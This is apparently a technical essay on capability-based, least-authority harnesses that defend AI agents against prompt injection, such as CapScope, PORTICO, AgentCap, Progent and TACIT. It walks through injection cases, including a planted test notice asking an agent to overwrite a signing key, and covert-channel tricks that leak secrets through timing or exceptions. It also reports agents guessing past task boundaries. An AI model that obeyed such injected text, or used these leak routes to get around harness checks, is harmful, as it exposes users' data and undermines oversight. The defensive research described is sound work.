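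The designers of KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system in commercial use since 1983, ran into the same fault. KeyKOS calls its capabilities keys and stores them in nodes, which have 16 slots each and can form trees, much like folders. A "fetch" key lets a program take keys out of a node but not put any in. *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, explains that this was "too strong", because a program could fetch a full key to a lower node and use it to change that node. The designers added the "sense" key, which returns only the weakest version of any key fetched through it. A full key to a node comes out as another sense key, and a key to a page of data comes out read-only.

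EROS, a later research system, separates the two restrictions. Its read-only right resembles the first wrapper because, as Shapiro points out, a read-only object may contain a read-write capability. Another right, called "weak", makes every capability fetched through a weak capability both read-only and weak. According to lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (2002), it also weakens any capability that a program stores through a weak capability.

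The operating system can apply these rules to every page and node, whatever they contain. A wrapper needs code for each type of object, but it can control access to objects the operating system doesn't define, such as a customer record in which the agent may read the order history but not the address.

`readOnly` wraps only the results that come back. That is enough for the operations above, but it would not be enough for `forEach(action)`, which passes each file in the folder to a function supplied by the agent. If the wrapper forwards this call unchanged, the agent's function receives the original, writable files. Miller describes a more general wrapper, the membrane, which wraps references passing in either direction. A membrane wraps the agent's function before the folder receives it, and that wrapper restricts any file the folder passes to the function.

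### Passwords in readable files

The wrapper returns data unchanged, because in the object-capability model data give information but no access. In real systems, data often do give access. For example, the shop's configuration file may contain the password to its production database. An agent that reads this file and can open network connections may be able to delete orders, even though every file is read-only.

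In 1984, Boebert used the same weakness to argue against capability systems. The example was a system that should let secret programs read public data but not write there, so that they cannot leak secrets. If a public program stores its write capability for a public file in that file, a secret program can read the capability and use it to write to the file. Boebert concluded that ordinary capability systems could not enforce the policy.

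Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if reading data can also transfer capabilities. KeyKOS, EROS and most other capability systems keep the two separate, so a program can be allowed to read a file's data without being able to take capabilities from it. Miller and colleagues accept Boebert's conclusion for systems that cannot tell the two kinds of transfer apart, as can happen when a capability is a string of bits. A database password is such a string, so the harness should remove it from what the agent reads or prevent the agent from using it to connect to the database.

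### Revoking access

A capability normally lasts indefinitely, but an exploration phase should end. Critics of capability systems have argued that they cannot take access back, because nobody can remove a reference that a program already has. Redell described a way around this in 1974, now called the caretaker pattern:

```
revocable(x):
    enabled = true
    forwarder = an object that
        passes each message to x if enabled, otherwise refuses it
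    switch = an object with
        off()  -> enabled = false
    return forwarder, switch
```

The harness gives the forwarder to the agent and keeps the switch. When the exploration phase ends, the harness calls `off()`, and the forwarder stops working for the agent and any sub-agent it was passed to. The critics are therefore right that the capability itself remains, but it no longer provides access.

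The simple caretaker works only if the object behind it does not return direct references. If the harness puts a caretaker around the read-only folder, `get` still returns a file wrapper that bypasses the switch. An agent that fetched a file before the phase ended could keep reading new versions of it afterwards. A membrane solves this by connecting every wrapper it makes to the same switch. Neither the caretaker nor the membrane can revoke data, so whatever the agent has already read stays in its context.

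EROS can also revoke a capability without a forwarder. Each object and most capabilities have a version number, and a capability works only while the two numbers match. Increasing the object's number disables every existing capability to it. This is useful for retiring an object, but a harness needs a forwarder to cut off one agent while leaving the developer's tools working.

Forwarders make it harder to find out who has access. Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of every program permitted to use an object. Miller points out that this list would omit any program that uses the object through a forwarder, so the good practice of using forwarders makes the list misleading. In a harness, a log of direct database connections may show only the forwarder, so the forwarder should record which agent sent each request.

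### What can be proved

The model's rules imply that an agent with `readOnly` access to the repository never writes to it through the references it holds. Suppose everything the agent has is data, a read-only wrapper, or an object it created from these. It can get a new reference only by creating another object or by receiving a reference. An object it creates can contain only references the agent already had, and a wrapper returns only data or another wrapper. After each step, the agent therefore still has only these three kinds of things, and none of them accepts `write`, `create` or `delete` for anything in the repository.

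This proof covers any instructions the agent might read and any code it might write, but it depends on several assumptions. The harness must give the agent only read-only references at the start, and nobody may send it a stronger one later. The data must not contain usable passwords. The operations behind the wrapper, such as `list` and `read`, must not change anything in the repository.

The platform also has to enforce the model's rules. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, require that programs cannot forge capabilities and that capabilities control all effects relevant to safety. Many common programming languages do not meet these requirements. C++ code can turn a number into a reference. Java's reflection feature can bypass the privacy of an object's fields, so code could take the writable folder out of the wrapper. Java also lets any code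 use some powerful system functions by name, without having received a reference to them.

A proof about a design may not hold for the software that implements it. In 2004, Shapiro described the EROS confinement mechanism as verified but said its implementation was not verified "and won't be".

### When the service behind a read makes changes

The assumption that read operations have no side effects is the weakest, because it concerns code that the harness may not control. Shapiro acknowledges that the operating system can enforce read-only access to its own pages and nodes but cannot tell whether an object implemented by a user's program is read-only. If that program deletes a message whenever someone reads it, a wrapper that permits only `read` still lets the agent delete messages.

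If the shop runs the service itself, it can solve this by restricting the service as well as the agent. Suppose the agent gets order totals from a small reporting program. If the harness creates that program with only a read-only reference to the orders table, the program's `read` operation cannot change the table, however badly it is written. The developer can then check the program's references instead of its code.

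KeyKOS automated a check of this kind. A component called a factory creates programs, and a customer can have another factory inspect the keys a new program will start with. If all the keys are harmless, as sense keys are, the customer can use the program on private data without trusting its author.

This doesn't work for services that have to change something when read, such as one-time links and metered databases, or for services that someone else has already started. Miller and Shapiro point out that a customer given access to a running service cannot tell what else the service is connected to. When the migration agent reads the vendor's website, no capability held by the agent or the shop restricts what the vendor's server does.

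### Timing signals from read-only access

Miller sets covert channels aside, as do Miller and Shapiro, so their arguments do not rule out leaks through timing. Rajunas and colleagues give an example that requires only read access. One program can signal another by choosing whether to read a shared page of data. Reading the page may cause the computer to load it from disk into memory. The second program then reads the same page and times the read. A fast read suggests that the page was already in memory.

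Capabilities make such signals harder to send. In KeyKOS, programs share nothing unless someone arranges it, so they cannot communicate through a forgotten shared file. Rajunas and colleagues also expect the activity of other programs to obscure timing signals, and suggest that simulated clocks could remove them. For an exploring agent, the risk is small if it has no network access and shares no pages with programs that an attacker could run. The risk is larger on a rented server that many customers share.

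### Giving references to a model that writes text

A language model produces text, so it cannot hold an unforgeable reference as a program can. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that their harness is not an object-capability system. The model still names files by strings, and the harness checks each name against a table of permissions.

An agent that only produces text could still use capabilities, because programs in capability systems don't handle references directly either. A KeyKOS program refers to a key by its slot number, and the operating system looks up the key in that program's own slots. A harness could do the same by giving the agent a numbered list of folders and files. If the agent writes "read item 3", the harness uses the third reference on that agent's list. The text "item 3" doesn't give anyone else access to that item, and a prompt injection that names item 50 fails if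 the list has only ten items.

Ordinary Unix systems already support part of this. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides with the same title as Hardy's article, applies file descriptors to the compiler problem. A launcher opens the debugging file and passes the file's descriptor to the compiler, so the compiler needs no right to open files by name. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities, but Unix uses ordinary access lists to control the channels for passing them.

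Hardy warns that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both, and argues that capabilities must be the foundation. Most agents run on systems without that foundation, so the harness has to block the older mechanisms itself. If it gives the agent a numbered list of read-only files but also an unrestricted shell, an injected prompt can lead the agent to bypass the list and use the shell to open any file the developer can open.

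## Least-authority systems built for AI agents

Even without a capability-based operating system, a harness can restrict an agent's authority by checking each request against permissions that the model cannot change. Several research systems, most of them from 2026, work this way. They differ mainly in whether the harness sets the permissions before the agent has read anything, at each stage of the task, or at each call.

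### CapScope

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a login module. CapScope, the harness built by Bouras and colleagues, first gives a language model only the developer's request and the project's file names, in a separate call. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code then checks the prediction and turns it into a limit for the whole task. An attacker's text in a file cannot raise this limit, because the harness sets it before the agent opens any file. A file name could also contain an instruction, but Bouras and colleagues did not test that.

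CapScope has three rules. Mint creates permissions, and only the harness can apply it, using trusted input such as the developer's request. The harness applies Mint again if the developer approves an extra permission later. Derive passes permissions to a sub-agent. The delegating agent proposes a set, and the harness drops anything beyond what that agent may pass on, so access to the `src` folder can shrink to one file but never grow. Invoke runs a tool call only if the agent making it has a permission that covers both the type of action and its inputs.

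In the login example, the main agent sends one sub-agent, the runner, to run the tests, and another, the patcher, to edit the code. An attacker has planted a test that prints an official-looking notice that the signing key has changed, with a request to write the new key into `src/auth/keys.py`. Anyone who knows that key can forge logins. The notice refers to no suspicious file or command, and a policy shared by both sub-agents would have to allow the edit because the repair requires changing the source code. CapScope blocks the edit because the runner, which read the notice, has no permission to write.

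Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects with one bug each. They put an instruction in one of five places, including the README, a code comment and test output, and ran each combination of project and place three times under each of four kinds of permission. That made 300 runs, 75 for each row of the table.

| Permissions | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
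|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy hardly helped, because it blocked familiar dangers such as `sudo`, but the injected actions were ordinary project operations. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the injected action in 34 runs, so most of the protection came from the harness rather than the model's judgement. The harness also slowed runs, partly because the model often retried refused actions.

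All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the main agent reads. Injected text can affect how that agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions it passes on. The experiment used only one model and small repairs, so the rates may not carry over to larger projects. Still, the drop from 33 to 3 is large enough to suggest that separate permissions for each sub-agent are worthwhile.

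CapScope limits an exploring agent's changes much better than its reading. By default, every agent can read the whole repository, and commands such as `grep` and `find` can search outside it. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not protect confidentiality. A permitted command can also run the project's own code, as pytest does when it imports test files. CapScope ignores the `>` symbol when it checks a command, so an agent without write permission could overwrite a file by sending the output of `grep` to it. CapScope leaves these cases to a sandbox, so an exploration phase would still need one.

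### PORTICO

CapScope fixes the limit for a task at the start, but an agent may need some permissions for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a harness component that withdraws a permission when the subgoal it served is finished. A written contract for each task lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request, what it may never have, and which events end a temporary permission.

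In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`, which converts data into a format for storage or transmission. The agent starts with access only to the API file, its test file and the command that runs those tests. It tries to read some notes about packaging, but PORTICO blocks the attempt because the contract forbids access to them. It then requests the serialization file. The contract allows this, so at the next step the agent receives temporary references to the file, called handles, and uses them to read and edit it. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles. The agent still remembers the file's name, but PORTICO rejects any attempt to use an old handle.

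The event that ends a permission has to come from a trusted source, such as a test that the harness ran or a decision by a person. The permission stays in place if the model merely writes that it has finished the subgoal. This rule also prevents an attacker from extending a permission by injecting a claim that the work is still going on.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system whose permissions never expired. Both completed all ten runs, with the same permissions granted at the same steps. When the agent then tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other system allowed them. In six more cases, which involved file writes, changes to Git data and network requests, PORTICO blocked every late action and the other system carried them all out.

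These results confirm that the expiry mechanism works, but they do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions, because the comparison system had no rule for refusing them. PORTICO's guarantee also holds only if every tool call passes through it and its catalogue of tools correctly identifies which files and effects each call involves. It must handle calls one at a time, or check a handle again just before the action. The contract must also be right, because PORTICO enforces the permissions in it even when they are mistaken.

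### Moving from exploring to acting

Most plan modes only add permissions when exploration ends. Once the developer approves the migration plan, the agent regains its editing tools and keeps its access to the production database and the web. With PORTICO's method, the harness could treat the approval as the end of exploration, cancel those read permissions, and grant only what the plan requires, such as permission to create an import script. If the agent later followed an instruction from the vendor's page, it could no longer look up customers' email addresses.

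Access could also expire partway through the exploration phase. The harness could cancel the agent's web access before opening the orders table, so that the attacker's delivery note could not lead the agent to misuse a web tool.

In the timeout example, the contract grants read and write access to the serialization file together, so an agent that asks only to inspect the file can also edit it. PORTICO can grant the two separately. In another task, it grants read-only access to a note and withdraws it after the inspection. A contract for a real exploration phase would have to separate read and write access for every resource, and allow writing only after someone approves the plan.

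*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that cancelling an agent's access stops future reads but does not stop the agent from using information it already has. Cancelling access also does not stop a request the agent has already sent. In the migration example, an hour-long count of the orders would keep running after the exploration phase ended, and keep its lock on the table, unless the harness also told the database to cancel the query.

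### Checking each call

Many harnesses control an agent only by choosing which tools it can see. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All of them let developers limit the list of tools, but by default none checked a call's inputs against a policy before running it. In a simulated payment system, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payments to an attacker's account, because the agent had access to the tool and the account number was in the right format.

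Hiding a tool therefore removes one way to do harm, but the agent can still misuse the tools that remain. A harness that hides the editing tools during exploration may still let the agent open any web address, including an address with private data written into it. Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a program that compares the inputs of each tool call with values the company has approved. It denied all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. This works well for payments, because a company knows its own accounts, but nobody can list in advance every page that a researcher will find useful.

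*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and requires a signed, short-lived token for each action. In its banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and can be used only once. The agent must first have obtained permission to check the balance, and the recipient must appear in the user's request or another trusted source. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the task completion rate fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

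AgentCap can also prevent an agent from holding permissions that are dangerous together, such as access to private data and a way to send messages out. A program checks each policy for such combinations before use. This addresses the lethal trifecta directly if the policy's author has labelled the tools and data correctly.

AgentCap's trust scoring is less suited to exploration. The system lowers an agent's trust score each time it refuses one of the agent's requests. By default, three refusals in a row are enough to cancel all the agent's permissions and isolate it. This is a reasonable response to an agent that is testing the policy for gaps on an attacker's behalf, but an agent exploring in good faith also makes wrong guesses about what it may open, and three in a row could end its work.

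Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes during the run. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, the harness accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new policy allows nothing extra. A program that checks logical formulas makes this comparison, so injected text cannot talk it into a different answer. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a rule that the user has set.

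Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs approval for the tools that read email and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to that recipient. If another email then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would also need approval to add the email-sending tool.

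On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every policy expansion approved automatically. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions. This is weak evidence about exploration, because non-sensitive read-only tools were allowed from the start. An agent that had to request each new source would presumably need approval more often.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent and AgentCap on the same tasks. When there were no attacks, Progent completed 68% of them and AgentCap completed 78%. They attribute the gap to Progent's policies, which allow only the input values that the policy-writing model predicted. They were testing a competing system, so the exact gap deserves some caution, but the restriction they describe is a real problem for exploration.

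### Foreseeing what an explorer needs

These systems all require someone to foresee what the agent will need, but an agent explores to find out what it does not yet know. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's task arrives as text, so a computer can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns the work. This is plausible for a request to email Alice a finished report. It is much harder for "research how to migrate this database", which does not mention the configuration files, old commits or archived tables that may matter.

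Models are not yet reliable at this kind of prediction. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* gives models 120 terminal tasks and has them predict which files each task needs to read, write or execute. According to the summary in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), coding agents often omit necessary permissions and grant unnecessary ones. Even with small repairs, CapScope's initial prediction left out permission to edit the source code in two of its seven failed runs.

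*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAUTH, a system that limits an agent to what the user's request specifies. It blocks tasks such as "read file X and follow the instructions" until the user states the actions explicitly. This stops text in the file from giving the agent new permissions, but the user has to read the file first to know which actions to state, which is work the agent was supposed to do.

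There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. For example, the migration agent could use either the production database or a folder of monthly reports to learn how many orders the shop receives. Either source is enough, and neither permission contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that no standard rule settles such choices and recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves access. Here, the reports are probably the better choice because reading them cannot slow down the checkout.

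Another method is to learn from experience. *PRISM* (2026) removes tools from an agent in a sandbox that can be reset, and records whether the agent still completes its task. It learns from these trials to predict which permissions a new task needs, with 88.7% accuracy. This should work best when a company gives its agents similar tasks repeatedly, because a one-time task, such as migrating an orders database, has few earlier runs to learn from.

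### Narrow grants, grants on request and broad grants

The developer can permit only the sources the agent seems to need, let it request others, or let it read widely from the start. Santos-Grueiro's tests of PORTICO give a rough comparison. They used 37 coding tasks, with five runs each, and a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B.

| Permissions | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract's scope |
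|---|---|---|
| Narrow starting permissions only | 21% | 100% |
| Narrow starting permissions, with more on request | 87% | 100% |
| Broad fixed list | 97% | 92% |

Many of these tasks were designed to need something outside the starting permissions, so 21% is not a typical result for narrow grants. The tasks also involved editing, which makes them an imperfect guide to exploration. Still, granting permissions on request recovered most of the lost work, and no run went out of scope.

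Requests in PORTICO do not fully solve the problem of foresight, because the agent can request only what the contract already mentions. Santos-Grueiro classified the causes of 80 unsuccessful runs. In 20, the temporary permission was too narrow, and in 15, the contract lacked an option the agent needed. A harness could accept requests for anything, but then someone would have to judge requests that nobody had planned for.

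That person may not provide much protection. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, and an exploring agent could produce a long series of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) recommends that the harness write the explanation for each request from facts it can trust, because injected text could control the agent's explanation. It also warns that small, reasonable grants can add up to far too much access. An approver should therefore be able to see everything the agent has already received as well as the latest file it requests.

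A language model can make some of these decisions instead. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses one to allow or deny each request for access to a file. The model's instructions are to allow access to files in the project folder, since agents usually need to explore existing code first, and to deny access to private keys and password files unless the task explicitly requires them. This saves the user many prompts. For files that the agent should never read, though, a fixed rule is a stronger safeguard, because this approach again depends on a model's judgement.

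Narrow read permissions can cause failures that are harder to notice than a refused write, which usually stops the task. An agent that is refused a read may carry on with what it has. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests for this failure, in which access control works correctly but the agent's answer looks complete despite missing important evidence. For instance, if the migration agent can read the current orders but not a separate table of archived ones, its plan may omit years of records. The harness could reduce this risk by attaching a list of refused reads to the plan, so that the developer can see what the agent did not check.

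Even systems built around least authority allow broad read access. CapScope allowed its agents to read the whole repository, Progent's tests allowed non-sensitive read-only tools, and AgentBouncer allows reads in the project folder. This makes sense for ordinary source code, because the developer can keep passwords out of a folder without knowing which of its files the agent will need. It makes less sense for a production database or the open web, where a read can expose customers' data, delay other users or send information out.

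Zhou and Zhang suggest approving exploration and action in stages. The user first authorises a limited exploration. The agent then uses what it finds to look for a plan that needs no further access, and requests any additional permissions separately. For the migration, the developer could let the agent read a few columns of the orders table, the vendor's downloaded manual, and the repository except for its passwords. The agent would have to request access to anything else, and would get permission to make changes only after the developer approved the plan.

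The request must still be clear enough to judge a plan against. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on underspecified requests and found that they usually guessed what the user wanted instead of failing. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. If the developer has not said whether the old database should stay online after the migration, the agent cannot find out through more read access, so it should ask before proposing a plan that shuts the database down.

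## Types that rule out side effects in agent-written code

The harnesses described so far check an agent's tool calls one at a time, as the agent makes them. An agent can also combine several calls in a short program, which the harness can check in full before running it. If the programming language records possible side effects, its compiler can reject a program that could have a forbidden one. This check comes closer to a guarantee than any filter on commands, because it covers every input the program might receive and does not depend on the model's honesty or skill.

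TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), built by Odersky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, works this way. It is an MCP server, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use it without modification. The agent sends it a snippet of Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language. If the compiler accepts the snippet, TACIT runs it and returns the result. Otherwise the agent gets the compiler's error messages and can try again. Snippets can reach files, the network and other programs only through a small library that comes with TACIT. The agent must have no other tools, because an ordinary shell would let it bypass the compiler.

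### Capture sets

A type describes a value, for example as a number or text, and the compiler uses types to reject mistakes such as dividing a number by a name. In TACIT, as in other object-capability systems, a capability is an ordinary value in the program. Scala's capture checking adds to each type a capture set, a list of the capabilities that a value of that type might use.

Suppose `log` is a capability for a file, and a function writes whatever text it receives to that file. The function's type is

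```
String ->{log} Unit
```

The function takes text (`String`), may use `log`, and returns no useful value (`Unit`). A function that capitalizes text needs no capability, so its capture set is empty and its type is `String -> String`. Scala's term for such a function is "pure". A capture set must list every capability the function could use, and may include some it never uses in practice. The compiler works out most capture sets, so the agent seldom has to write them.

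### Processing a secret without revealing it

The company can mark certain folders as secret. TACIT returns the contents of their files inside a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent's code can work on them only through operations such as `map`:

```
def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies a function `f` to the hidden value and wraps the result again. The arrow `->` has no capture set, so `f` must be pure.

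Suppose the shop's customer list is in a secret folder, and the migration agent wants to count its lines. The compiler accepts this snippet:

```
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val customers = readClassified("/shop/private/customers.csv")
  val lines = customers.map(text => text.count(c => c == '\n'))
  println(lines)
}
```

Counting line breaks needs no capability, so the function passed to `map` is pure and `lines` is a wrapped number. When the snippet prints `lines`, the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The actual number appears in the user's terminal, which the agent cannot see.

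The compiler would reject the snippet if it included this line:

```
customers.map(text => println(text))
```

Printing needs a capability, because printed text normally goes back to the agent's model. The printing function therefore has type `String ->{io} Unit`, where `io` is the printing capability, and `map` rejects it because `map` requires an empty capture set. Sending the list to a website or writing it to a file inside `map` fails for the same reason. In tests by Odersky and colleagues, the compiler rejected snippets that tried to print a GitHub key and to write secret text to a file.

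A sandbox might not stop such a leak, because it may have to let the agent read the file and contact its own model, and the leak consists of doing one after the other. The compiler can detect the leak because it tracks what each function does with the value.

The wrapper hides the data even from the agent's own model, which is sensible if that model runs on another company's servers. But this makes exploration harder, because the agent needed the line count to plan the migration and only the user has seen it. The user could give the agent the count, or the company could add a library function that reveals only counts and limits how many it reveals.

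TACIT also lets the agent send wrapped text to a second model that the company trusts, such as one running on its own computer, and the reply comes back wrapped. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, lets the trusted model write new code after it has seen the secret, and the compiler checks that code under the same rules. This helps when the file's format is unknown, because the first agent cannot look at the file to learn how to process it.

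### Temporary access to files

In the accepted snippet, `requestFileSystem` gives the code between the braces a capability for one folder. The access ends with the closing brace. An agent might try to keep it by returning a function for later use:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  () => access("/shop/settings.conf").read()
}
later()
```

The function in the middle would read the file only when the last line calls the function, after the access has ended. Its capture set includes the folder's capability, which the compiler does not allow in the block's result, so the compiler rejects the snippet. This prevents the agent from keeping the reference at all, whereas a harness with a caretaker can switch off a reference that the agent has kept.

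The compiler cannot check everything in advance. A program may compute a file's path while it runs, so the library checks at that point whether the path is inside the permitted folder. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* likewise describes a web tool that checks each site against an allow-list at run time.

The file objects in TACIT's published library have `write` and `delete` operations as well as `read`, so code with access to the shop's folder could change ordinary files there. For an exploration phase, a developer would have to supply a version of the library without `write` and `delete`. The compiler would then reject a call to `write` as an unknown name. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) offers another option, sorting capabilities into kinds so that a type can permit only read-only ones.

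### Safe mode and the trusted parts

Odersky and colleagues require three properties of the language. Capability safety means that code cannot forge capabilities or hide that it needs them. Capability completeness means that capabilities control every effect relevant to safety, except those that the system can contain at run time. Local purity means that a type can limit one part of a program to certain capabilities, or to none, while the rest can use others. The `Classified` wrapper depends on all three properties.

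Ordinary Scala does not have these properties, so TACIT compiles agents' code in a restricted form of the language called safe mode. According to Scala's *Safe Mode*, this form forbids unchecked type casts, which let a programmer declare a value's type without the compiler verifying it, as well as reflection, annotations that switch off checks, and a module of deliberately unsafe features. Any of these could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. Safe mode also turns on capture checking, including for changes to data in memory, and lets code use a global library object only if that object is safe too.

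TACIT assumes that the agent's model may be working for an attacker, and it treats everything the model reads or writes as untrusted. It relies on the Scala compiler, the capability library, the software that runs the accepted code, and the second model if there is one, so a mistake in any of these could break the guarantee.

### Tests with secret files

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, such as listing a program's features or summarising a secret incident report, and ran each with 10 prompt injections. In another 11 tasks, the user was the attacker. Five asked for the secrets directly, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency. Each model did everything twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text.

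| Model | Secrets | Leaks, injected tasks | Leaks, malicious users | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 0 of 120 | 0 of 11 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 0 of 120 | 2 of 11 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 0 of 120 | 0 of 11 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 3 of 120 | 8 of 11 | 88.3% |

The wrapper stopped every leak, but the injections alone would have been a weak test, since only 3 of 240 worked even without it. Most of the evidence comes from the malicious users, who got secrets from MiniMax in 8 of 11 tasks without the wrapper. The higher completion rates with wrapped secrets may be a product of the setup, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection when the secrets weren't wrapped.

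The group also ran TACIT and LACUNA on the AgentDojo benchmark and compared them with published results for CaMeL. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the number of successful attacks.

| Model | Design | Banking | Office | Chat | Travel | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 |
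| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 63.6 | 7 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 |
| o4-mini | LACUNA | 66.0 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 1 |

Each row covers more than 900 attacks, so all three designs stopped nearly all of them. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for Gemini but not for o4-mini, which completed 81% of the office tasks with CaMeL and 53% with TACIT. The comparison doesn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many tasks either design prevents an agent from completing.

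The one attack that succeeded against TACIT put praise for one hotel into the reviews of another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which the benchmark counted as a success for the attacker. TACIT permitted the quotation because the user is allowed to read public reviews. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that an attacker can still misuse a capability that the task needs.

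### Joe-E

Researchers used types to rule out side effects long before AI agents. *Verifiable Functional Purity in Java* (Finifter, Mettler and colleagues, 2008) is about automatically checking that a piece of Java code only computes a result. The method relies on Joe-E, a restricted version of Java described in full in *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010).

Joe-E removes the parts of Java that give every piece of code access to files and the network. It also requires all global data to be immutable. Code can therefore affect only what it receives, and the types of its inputs show what that is. Code that receives only immutable data can't change anything outside itself.

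Mettler and colleagues give the example of an image viewer that accepts plug-ins from strangers. A plug-in receives the bytes of an image file and returns a picture. Joe-E's checker confirms that the plug-in is immutable, so it cannot store data from one image and use it when decoding the next. A malicious plug-in can return the wrong picture, but it cannot send the image to anyone or write to a file.

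The team also converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines, so the method works on programs of a realistic size. An exploring agent could use such a parser to read the vendor's web pages. If a malicious page exploited a bug in the parser, the parser could only return the wrong text, though that text could still contain a prompt injection.

Joe-E's checker verifies immutability before the program runs, although Odersky and colleagues class Joe-E among the languages that rely only on run-time checks. Scala's capture sets are more precise, because they can show that a function uses one particular file and nothing else.

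### Remote reads and outside programs

Local purity applies to computing with data the program already has. To get data from elsewhere, the agent's code must use a capability. In TACIT, `httpGet` requires a network capability for a list of approved sites, so the compiler can prove that a function without that capability never opens a web page. When code uses the capability, the request leaves the computer, and the vendor's server may log it, bill for it or delete something in response. The agent can also put any data that is not wrapped into the request's address.

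The same is true of the shop's database. A pure function can count incomplete orders once the rows have arrived, but the query that fetches them still locks the table against restructuring, and a type on the agent's side cannot prevent that lock.

TACIT can also start other programs from an approved list, and Scala's checks don't cover those programs. Odersky and colleagues suggest `git diff` as a safe entry, although a user's settings can make that command start another program. They recommend adding a sandbox for systems where security is critical.

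### Leaks through exceptions and timing

A pure function can still reveal information by failing. Dividing by zero, for example, throws an exception, an error that interrupts the program and may carry a message. A function inside `map` could throw an exception only if a password begins with "A", or put the whole password in the message. Scala's safe mode doesn't forbid this. The stated reason is that so many operations can fail that requiring a capability for every possible exception would be impractical.

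TACIT instead catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other secret. In the AgentDojo tests, it hid all errors raised by functions that worked on wrapped data. This prevented the leak but made mistakes hard to notice, because the agent's code appeared to succeed while the user received an empty answer.

The type of `Try`, the tool that catches exceptions, at first wrongly declared the caught result pure, even though code that opens the result can throw the stored exception again. Pham and colleagues corrected the type and used the proof checker Lean to prove their extension of capture checking sound for a small model of the language. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode as a whole still needs a proof that it guarantees the intended properties.

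Running time is another covert channel, and TACIT does not address it. A function could loop for a minute if the first bit of a key is 1 and finish at once if it is 0. If the agent can detect the delay, perhaps through a time-out message, it learns one bit, and 128 such snippets would reveal a 128-bit encryption key. The harness could limit how many snippets can use the same secret. The harness also needs a time limit because a pure function can run forever, which neither Scala's types nor Joe-E's prevent.

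### Code that the compiler takes on trust

TACIT's `chat` function, which passes text to the second model, needs no capability, so the compiler treats it as pure. But calling a model usually means sending a request. If the model runs on someone else's servers, `chat` can send a secret outside the company even though its capture set is empty.

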